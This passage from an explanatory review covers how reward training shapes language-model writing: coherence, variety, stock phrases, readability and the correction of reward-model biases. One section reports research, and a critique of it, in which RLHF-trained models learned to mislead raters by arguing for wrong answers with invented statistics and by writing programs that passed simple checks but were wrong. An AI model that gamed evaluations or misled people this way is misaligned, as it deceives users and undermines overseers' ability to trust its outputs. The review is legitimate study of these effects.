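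Raters compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would be preferred half the time, so the policy's summaries were better than the demonstrations it had learned from. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did even better, winning about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

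Reward training raised scores on all four scales, most of all for coverage. Coverage also tracked overall quality closely across models, while every model scored highly for coherence. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy received a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the posters. These results fit the condition above, because the models already wrote clear sentences and raters mostly rewarded them for choosing the right things to say.

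The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of rewards. The supervised model learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while the policy also benefited from thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised judgement. In a fair test, people would have spent the same hours writing excellent summaries, and a model would have been fine-tuned on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would have been too expensive.

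The policies were also tested on news articles without further training, and the results show how much relevance depends on what the reader already knows. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, while the "highlights" that news sites had published with the articles averaged 5.54. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, partly because the copied text was longer. Corrected for length, its score was 5.68, still slightly above the highlights.

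The researchers then looked at 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editors had written for people who had seen the headline, which the raters had not. In 10, the highlights included information that was not in the article. These highlights might have been relevant on the original web page.

### Following instructions

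For InstructGPT, relevance mostly meant doing what the user had asked. GPT-3 often wrote fluent text that failed to do this. When Ouyang and colleagues asked both models in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, none of them about a frog.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. That figure reflects the whole training procedure, including the demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to the model trained only on demonstrations, and 71% of the time to GPT-3 with a prompt that two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying to perfect to make it follow instructions.

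The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to estimate roughly how much each part of the process contributed. An 85% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1.73, and a 73% win rate to about 1.0. By this estimate, reward training supplied nearly three-fifths of the improvement and the demonstrations the rest. The good prompt alone closed almost half of the gap, without any training. The formula assumes that differences in preference add up, which may not be true of real judgements.

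The prompt's success suggests that GPT-3 could already write relevant answers but rarely did so unless asked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and notes that the training took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. This agrees with later evidence from mathematics that rewards mainly make a model's occasional successes more frequent.

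Raters also answered yes-or-no questions about each response. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and more often followed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, its answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of these gains over GPT-3 may have come from the demonstrations rather than from reward training.

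One result does separate the effects of supervised training and reward training on something close to coherence. Raters scored how well different models continued prompts taken from a test of offensive language. The supervised model had the lowest score for continuity, and raters liked its output least, perhaps because it wrote very short or broken responses. Reward training seems to have fixed a weakness that the demonstrations had left or caused, at least on these unusual prompts.

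InstructGPT could also give relevant, coherent answers that made little sense. When asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it gave an orderly paragraph of theories about why people need to eat socks, though it mentioned that no hard evidence supported them. GPT-3 had responded to the same question by drifting into a dialogue about the flavour of the awakened mind. InstructGPT's answer is much more relevant and coherent, but it still accepts a premise that any reader would reject.

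### Scores near the top of the scale

If models from 2020 already scored highly for coherence, a scale of this kind will barely distinguish current chatbots on short texts. Suppose raters give a 7 to 95% of one model's answers and 97% of another's. A developer would need about 770 ratings of each model before the gap was twice its typical random error. This also affects training, because a policy can't learn which drafts are better from a score that is the same for all of them.

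Scores reach the top of a coarse scale fastest. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a larger language model scores stories from 0 to 3 for readability, narrative coherence and creativity, and the reward adds an incentive based on length. Four levels may be enough for that project's small models, which had processed between 20 million and 900 million words before reward training began, but they would hardly distinguish two good modern chatbots. The length incentive also means that the total reward could rise because stories get longer, even if they are no more coherent.

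Direct comparisons avoid the ceiling, since a judge can prefer one of two texts that would both score a 7. *Writing-RL* (2025) uses comparisons as the reward for long-form writing and gradually changes the reference texts that the policy's writing is compared with. But a comparison gives only one verdict, so the developer can't tell whether coherence decided it.

Language models have more room for improvement on longer texts. *UniCreative* (2026) states that they still suffer from "myopia" and inconsistency in long stories, but the study it cites for this is from 2023, which is old for evidence about a fast-moving technology.

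### Long texts

Length threatens global coherence much more than local coherence. A 10-sentence text has 9 pairs of adjacent sentences and 45 pairs in all, while a 300-sentence text has 299 adjacent pairs and 44,850 in all. Any of these pairs could contain a contradiction. The risk of drifting off topic also grows with length. If each sentence has a 2% chance of leaving the topic permanently, 18% of 10-sentence answers will drift, as will over 99% of 300-sentence stories.

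A careful reader checks for contradictions by remembering the main facts and noticing when a new sentence conflicts with them, not by comparing tens of thousands of pairs of sentences. At 250 words a minute, reading a 3,750-word text once takes 15 minutes, so comparing two such texts takes half an hour. A rater who has only a few minutes has to sample passages. A language model can process the whole text quickly, but it may still miss a conflict between distant passages. Language-model judges have also done little better than chance at choosing the better of two literary texts.

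Stories also lack a reference answer. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) points out that "correctness" has no clear meaning for a story and that large collections of human judgements are hard to obtain. It therefore turns the task into predicting the next chapter of an existing book from a plot sketch and information about the characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on this task quickly overfitted, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning that comes before the chapter. The real chapter gives training a definite target, though a different chapter might continue the book just as well.

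Other projects reward the writing directly. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write very long texts, without first fine-tuning it on example texts. The paper argues that examples written by existing models would limit the new model to those models' level. It reports that reinforcement learning clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning and that the finished model led two benchmarks of long-form writing. The design of the reward, reasoning before writing, and extra pretraining on long texts all mattered. *Writing-RL* also reports large gains, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found that training on long outputs improved their reasoning about long inputs.

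*POLARIS* (2026) shows how little data such training can use. It trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 1,388 pairs of prompts and stories, derived from 100 published anthologies, using only four graphics processors. At every training step, a leading language model scored the policy's stories on 16 main criteria and two catch-all ones, and had to cite evidence from the text for each score. This makes the judge easier to audit, because a person can quickly check the cited passages. Citations help more with a clumsy sentence than with a plot that never resolves, since no single passage shows what is missing.

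These projects give good reason to think that rewards can improve long-form writing, but they are weaker evidence about coherence. An overall score can rise because of better style, greater length or a stronger opening, and a policy trained on one judge's scores may do well with a similar judge because of qualities that human readers would not value. Before using a judge as a reward, researchers could test it more directly by planting contradictions in finished stories, at known distances from the passages they contradict, and measuring how often the judge detects them.

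### More convincing without being more correct

The main objection to training for coherence is that readers use it as a clue to correctness. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong and 25 of those contradict themselves, a reader who rejects only the self-contradictory answers approves 75, including 25 wrong ones. If training removes the contradictions but corrects nothing, the reader approves all 100, including 50 wrong ones. Approval rises by a third, and the reader can no longer catch any of the errors.

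*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a very similar result. In the main task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and writing an argument for it. The researchers trained the model against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and one to general votes from Chatbot Arena. In a second task, another model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because a trial had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

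The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes per answer, with access to the passage, and the students had ten minutes per program. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after reward training. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct. It includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

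| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | People's error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they were not being lazy.

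The arguments suggest why. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, and its invented evidence was more persuasive. One reader accepted a false claim about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote.

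The passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so a three-minute limit is severe and explains part of the result. But raters who work quickly on long documents may face similar time pressure.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a more serious problem. They found that the code cut passages off after a few hundred tokens during training. According to a check with GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

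They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the source. For the programming task, they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun that experiment.

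Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often cannot check a long source either. That reasonably describes a hurried rater, but it does not explain why the policy should be unable to read the passage. Their paper had also presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. The human results are still evidence that people accept more wrong answers after a model has trained against a judge that cannot check its answers, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

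The Reddit experiments support the same conclusion. Their reward model received the whole post along with each summary, and it detected swapped roles 97% of the time. A developer who wants coherent text to also be accurate should therefore give the policy, the reward model and the raters access to the source, and give the raters enough time to read it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it remains unknown whether people would judge the better-informed policy's wrong answers any more accurately.

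## Judging wording, variety and readability

Suppose forty schools ask the same model for a paragraph about the Great Wall, and every paragraph opens with "Have you ever wondered". Each teacher sees one paragraph and may like it. Only someone who compares all forty will notice the repetition, and a rater choosing between two responses to one prompt never makes that comparison. Most scores also don't reflect some faults that are present in a single text, such as a sentence that is true, relevant and grammatical but has to be read twice.

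### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. If a model opens its paragraph in one of three ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance that two paragraphs open the same way is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. One divided by this figure gives the effective number of choices, here 2.6. Three equally likely openings would give exactly 3.

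Whole texts almost never match word for word, so researchers measure variety by comparing one feature, such as a character's name, or by scoring how similar two texts are. A common method uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. Another counts shared words. The two methods can give different results, because ten rewordings of one joke share few words but have the same punchline. A program that printed random words would also score high on variety, so a variety score means little without a quality score.

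The right amount of variety depends on the request. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, suggest asking which distribution the outputs should match. Every answer to "Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon?" should be no. If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up a tenth of the time, but GPT-4o may answer 7 in over 60% of cases. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models told to choose evenly gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For stories and newsletters, the natural comparison is the range of texts people write.

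### How a preference for typical text narrows the output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, the preference for familiar, predictable wording. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge easily read statements as truer. If raters carry these habits into their comparisons, the reward for a response has two parts:

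r(x, y) = true quality + α × log πref(y|x)

The second part uses the reference model's probability as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the exact solution gives a factor of exp((α / β) × log πref(y|x)), which is the same as πref(y|x) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the πref(y|x) already there gives

new probability of y ∝ πref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

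When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. The policy then raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to one. Any power above 1 shifts probability from the rare responses to the common ones.

The table applies this to three equally good openings for the newsletter paragraph, with α at 0.1.

| β | Power | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Opening 3 | Chance that two paragraphs match | Effective number of openings |
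|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38% | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 58.2% | 27.1% | 14.7% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 78.1% | 16.9% | 5.0% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 91% | 1.1 |

If α were zero, the openings would keep their original shares for every value of β. But a real reward model seldom gives equally good texts exactly equal scores, and training amplifies accidental differences too. Unlike these accidental differences, typicality bias always favours whatever the reference model was already most likely to write.

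*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the response that was more probable under a pretrained model as more helpful. The estimate of α is 0.57 ± 0.07 when a Llama model supplies the probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 when a GLM model does.

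These figures are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the better written one may also be more probable. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is 200 times as large for a response of 200 tokens. Dividing 0.57 by 200 gives about 0.003, and with β at 0.1 the power is then only 1.03. For a joke of 20 tokens it would be about 1.3. This conversion is rough, since helpfulness ratings and reward scores use different scales, but it suggests that typicality bias alone may narrow long texts much less than in the table.

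Users can get much of the lost variety back by asking for it. The paper is named after a prompting technique that asks the model for several responses along with their probabilities. Thirty people rated how different the jokes in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, those requested as a list 2.93, and those requested with probabilities 3.01. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for a list, though the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

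### How much of the loss comes from rewards

Researchers noticed the loss of variety before they had this explanation. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained by supervised fine-tuning with models that had also been through RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that RLHF made the summaries in those experiments less varied, both for the same post and across different posts, but made no meaningful difference when the models followed general instructions.

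Later studies disagree about which stage of training is responsible for the loss of variety. Hu and colleagues cite a benchmark on which every stage, from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, reduced variety further. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which some model families lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during direct preference optimisation. A developer whose chatbot repeats itself therefore cannot assume that the rewards caused it, and needs to sample from the model before and after each stage to find the cause.

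Trained models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models with two to four billion parameters. They divided the chance that two of a model's responses match by the same chance for people's responses, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On questions from opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they scored similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at the low end a model's programs were more varied than people's.

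Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's and people's chances of a match differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, they differ by at most 10 percentage points. It follows that a model that imitates people ever more closely must end up as varied as they are. Reward training aims at a different distribution, so if the reward favours typical text, more training data will not restore the variety.

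### The same characters in every story

Characters' names are easy to compare. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, using several methods of choosing names. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model chose evenly from 14 names. If 30 pupils each asked such a model for a story with one named character, about 32 of the 435 pairs of pupils would have characters with the same first name.

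Banning the overused names led the models to overuse new ones, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. This suggests that the repetition comes from how narrowly a model chooses, and that a list of forbidden words stops only the current repetitions.

Hamilton and Mimno (*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, 2026) looked for the source of one stock story. They gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five short prompts such as "Tell me a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Elias was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

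The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model OLMo 3, so the researchers could search it. The 11 words were rare in the web text used for pretraining. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later training data contained any of them, but their share rose from stage to stage.

| Stage of training | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
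| Direct preference optimisation | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of these stories in the data cannot explain how often the models write them. They speculate that training steers models away from the fan fiction and adult content that fill much of the data, leaving harmless stories like the one about the lighthouse keeper. Reward training could plausibly cause this kind of amplification. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.42 multiplies the odds by about 66, enough to raise a share from 10% to 88%. That difference corresponds to raters choosing the lighthouse story 60% of the time.

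A simpler possibility, though, is that a model learned to write about lighthouses by imitation. Most stories in the training data probably answer specific requests, while the experiment used open-ended prompts. Imitation could explain the result if the few open-ended requests in the data mostly received lighthouse stories. For the preference data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted responses. Comparing these with the rejected ones would show whether the preferences favoured lighthouses.

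A simple version of typicality bias also doesn't explain the stock story well. Elias is not a typical name in novels or on the web, so a preference for text that is probable under a pretrained model should not favour it. The bias could still play a part if supervised fine-tuning had already made the name likely, because reward training starts from the fine-tuned model.

### "Not X but Y"

Generated text also repeats sentence patterns. Many readers recognise chatbots by sentences such as "This is not a wall. It is a monument to human ambition." Rhetoricians call this figure epanorthosis, a correction that replaces an expression with a stronger or more exact one. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted it in texts by Claude models of three sizes and in human texts of the same genres.

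| Genre | Uses per 10,000 words, people | Uses per 10,000 words, models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

Only the differences for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Boggia notes that neither would remain significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches are also old, and include some by Lincoln and Jefferson.

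The counting program may also distort the comparison. Boggia checked an Italian version by hand and found that 82% of its matches in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text, where the same words usually mark an ordinary contrast. If the English version makes similar mistakes, the true rates in speeches would be about 27 for models and under 3 for people, and both would be close to 1 in informal answers. The models' excess in speeches would then be much larger than in the table, and their shortfall in informal answers might not exist.

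A correction is useful when readers might hold the view it rejects, so "The wall is not visible from the Moon" belongs in the newsletter. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies the Mandarin version of the pattern and also judges it by whether it suits its context, because a count shows only how often models use it.

Boggia blames advertising copy in the pretraining data and, above all, raters' preference for confident phrasing, but did not compare models before and after reward training. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, come closer to testing the cause. They studied the related phrase "rather than", which was seven times as frequent in language processing papers in 2026 as in 2019. In public preference data, raters favoured responses that used the phrase. Reward models also scored the same sentence higher with the phrase than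 without it. Asking models to be honest made them use it more, perhaps because rejecting a claim looks scrupulous.

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit is a side effect of training on preference pairs. As with the single words that raters may favour, the evidence shows a preference that training could pass on to a model, but it doesn't show how much of the phrase's rise in published papers comes from that preference.

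### Sentences that are hard to read

A text can avoid every stock phrase and still be tiring to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) counts six features that psychologists have linked to slow or effortful reading. The examples here are invented.

| Feature | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | The myth pupils repeat is old. | The myth that pupils repeat is old. |
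| Noun used as a verb | Headline the correction. | Put the correction in the headline. |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | The paragraph forgets its readers. | The writer forgot the readers. |
| Stacked nouns | School newsletter myth correction | A correction of a myth in the school newsletter |
| Related words far apart | The wall, which workers built over many centuries, crumbles. | The wall crumbles. Workers built it over many centuries. |
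| Rare word pair | Visibility folklore | Stories about what people can see |

Several of these save words but leave the reader to work out how the remaining ones fit together. For instance, "the myth pupils repeat" leaves out the "that" which would mark the start of a new clause.

The study covered nine frontier and near-frontier models: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model held ten conversations with a simulated user, worked on bugs in five software projects, and wrote 70 essays on school assignments. The researchers compared the conversations with film subtitles, the coding replies with posts on Stack Exchange, and the essays with highly rated essays by American pupils.

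All nine models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. Most also stacked more nouns together, put related words further apart, and left out "that" more often in conversation. Some of the human texts are better matches than others. Film characters seldom give advice in paragraphs, so subtitles are a weak standard for a chatbot's replies. The comparison of rare word pairs uses only the human essays, which are a closer match.

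A second comparison needs no matching human texts. Clark and colleagues had a translation program turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning. If a feature becomes less common after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same content without it. Most of the features became less common for most of the frontier models, though the changes were smaller in the essays. Translation programs tend to make anyone's style less distinctive, so the method itself could have caused part of the drop. However, the rare word pairs hardly changed for two Llama models and for the version of Olmo 3 trained only to predict text. The change was larger for Olmo's chat version, and for its reasoning version it was as large as for the frontier models. This suggests that the later stages of training are responsible, although the three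 versions differ in more than their rewards.

Clark and colleagues counted constructions and did not test how well people understood the texts. Results from broader measures of readability are milder. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared models' legal answers in Spanish with experts' answers and found that the models' prose was only modestly denser. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that papers at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, have become harder to read since 2021 and now contain more stacked nouns. But the conference also dropped its page limits in 2021, which may explain part of the change.

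Newer models don't inevitably write denser prose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the margins of error did not overlap. The comparison doesn't show which change in training caused the difference.

### Do rewards for correct answers make prose dense?

Clark and colleagues suggest that the density comes from verifiable rewards combined with pressure to save tokens. A check on a mathematics answer gives the same reward whether or not a person could follow the explanation. If tokens are limited or penalized, the policy gets more reward by packing more into each one.

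The researchers tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The model had to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, one usually slightly shorter than the other, and some of the choices involved an optional "that". They trained the model using GRPO with a penalty for length, and repeated the training with three random starting points.

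Without a KL penalty, the model almost always chose the short form in all three runs at every length penalty tested, and did so in over 98% of cases for the two trained constructions with an optional "that". People use both forms and choose by context. For example, they include "that" more often when the next words are hard to predict. With the KL coefficient β at 0.04, the model also moved towards the short forms, but more gradually. It dropped "that" in similar constructions it had not been trained on, such as "sure that" and "so that". Transfer to unrelated constructions was much weaker, appearing in one of the four tested and only without the KL penalty.

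The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, and that part of the change carries over to new constructions. It supports the wider explanation only partly, because a penalty on tokens almost inevitably favours the shorter of two correct sentences. The experiment also did not test whether the penalty produces lifeless subjects or strange word pairs, the two features that all nine large models overused. In runs that rewarded correct answers without a length penalty, the preference for short forms ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random start. In this small model, then, the length penalty pushed the style towards density, while rewarding correctness alone did not push it in any consistent direction.

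Nobody outside the companies that train the largest models knows how strongly they penalise length. Other parts of training encourage longer answers, since raters often prefer them and some loss functions make bad answers longer. A frontier model may therefore write long answers in dense sentences.

### Mixing languages

Rewards for correctness can make text hard to read even without pressure to be brief. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with automatic checks and no prior supervised fine-tuning. It became good at mathematics and wrote longer reasoning as training went on, but the reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. The checks covered only the final answer and the format of the response, so switching languages did not lower the reward.

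When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward equal to the fraction of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and 15% of the words are in the wrong language. The policy then loses 0.15 points, so mixing languages increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. The consistency reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people preferred the result.

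The drop in performance might mean that switching languages sometimes helped the model reason, or only that training for any second goal somewhat weakens training for the first. The reward also measures just one aspect of readability, so a page of hard-to-read stacked nouns would get the full score if it were entirely in English.

### Tired readers

Perhaps readers dislike these sentences only because they see them so often. A phrase that pleases a reader the first time can irritate the same reader the hundredth time, and a few widely used chatbots can repeat it that often in a short period. If so, the raters who liked the phrase judged it correctly, but they were judging a single response and couldn't take the repetition into account.

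In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two of the researchers read 1,000 passages containing "rather than" without being told where they came from, and marked the uses that annoyed them. They marked almost none of the uses from 2019 but about one in ten from 2026. This is some evidence that they weren't just sick of the phrase, because then the older uses should have annoyed them too. The annoying uses also tended to disparage the rejected alternative, and the alternative was more often a view that no competent author would hold, which is a fault in the writing regardless of what the reader has seen before.

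The test does not rule out fatigue. The two readers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, as one would expect if the reaction depended partly on the reader. The phrase already irritated them, which was why they started the study. Although the source was hidden, they saw the neighbouring sentences, where a mention of recent chatbots would reveal the date.

Repeating the phrase makes it more likely to annoy a reader, even if each use has only a small chance of doing so. In 2026 the phrase appeared about once per 1,000 words, so a 7,000-word paper contains about seven uses. If each use has a one-in-ten chance of annoying a given reader, that reader will be annoyed at least once in 52% of papers, which matches the researchers' finding of about half. Only about one in five 200-word chatbot responses would contain the phrase. Raters who compare such responses would rarely see it twice, so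 their choices can reward each use but contain almost no information about the effect of repetition.

A developer could measure that effect by asking people to read twenty responses by the same model, in random order, and rate each one. If responses that contain a certain phrase get lower ratings as readers see it again, fatigue is part of the cause. If readers dislike the phrase the first time they see it, the raters behind the training data had different tastes or read less carefully.

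## Correcting a bias and checking that it has gone

A developer can correct a bias by changing the preference pairs, the reward model, the score that the policy receives, or the judge. Most of the corrections tested so far reduce the bias they target. Their other effects are harder to find, because training that used to lengthen answers may now push the policy towards another feature that the reward model overvalues.

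### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Reward models overvalue jargon partly because their training pairs seldom separate it from expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues created new pairs that separate the two. They searched the training data for pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response with that feature added. They then labeled the original preferred response as better than the rewritten one. Finally, they trained the reward models further on the new pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too artificial.

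Miscalibration (the share of test pairs on which a reward model disagrees with most people) fell on average from 39.4% to 32.5%, but results differed widely between features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The two features that got worse had needed little correction, because the reward models already chose them about as often as people did. In the new pairs, each added feature appears only in the rejected response, so a reward model can fit the pairs by giving the feature a lower score everywhere, even where a list, for example, would help the reader. Including pairs in which the better response has the list might prevent this.

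Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, so the retraining seems to have done little harm to the models' general ability. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only reward models and did not train a policy to see whether its writing improved.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Another correction leaves the training data alone and edits the reward model's internal state. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes the reward from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over responses that had a feature and over responses that lacked it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction, p. They then replaced h with

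h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far the response lies along the direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 1, nothing along that direction can affect the reward. The method needs few examples and works on an already trained reward model.

The researchers used school mathematics problems to find a direction for length, because padding a solution does not change whether it is right. They compared correct solutions of about 170 words, padded versions of them of about 480 words, and wrong solutions of about 180 words. A reward model without length bias would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with or without padding. An older reward model did so more often when the correct solution was padded.

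Several recent reward models were biased against length and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. The overcorrection depends on the task. The eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model penalised padding in mathematics, but its scores still rose with length on the general prompts of RewardBench 2 (a correlation of 0.27). Subtracting a further length penalty from such a model's scores may therefore improve its scoring on some requests and worsen it on others.

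Removing the length direction narrowed the gap for both kinds of reward model without lowering accuracy on unpadded solutions. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. Afterwards, they tended to score direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. In three of the five models, the method also reduced position bias, which is a preference for an answer because of its place in a list of options.

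The best strength for a correction varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model preferred in an answer and its ability to judge that question. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. A reward model that already links confidence to correctness can evidently lose useful information along with the bias.

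Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction for length and did not change after the correction for hedging. Fein and colleagues counted any loss smaller than five points as acceptable. That threshold is generous, since about five points separated the top five reward models on the benchmark's ranking.

The method failed for sycophancy. In the test, a user suggested an answer to a question that the reward model could judge correctly without the suggestion. The five reward models favoured wrong suggestions between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce this error without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement and accuracy seem to share a direction, perhaps because users in the training data were often right. Fein and colleagues also class a bias towards the writing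 style of particular language models as resistant. The correlation between reward and resemblance to one model's style averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

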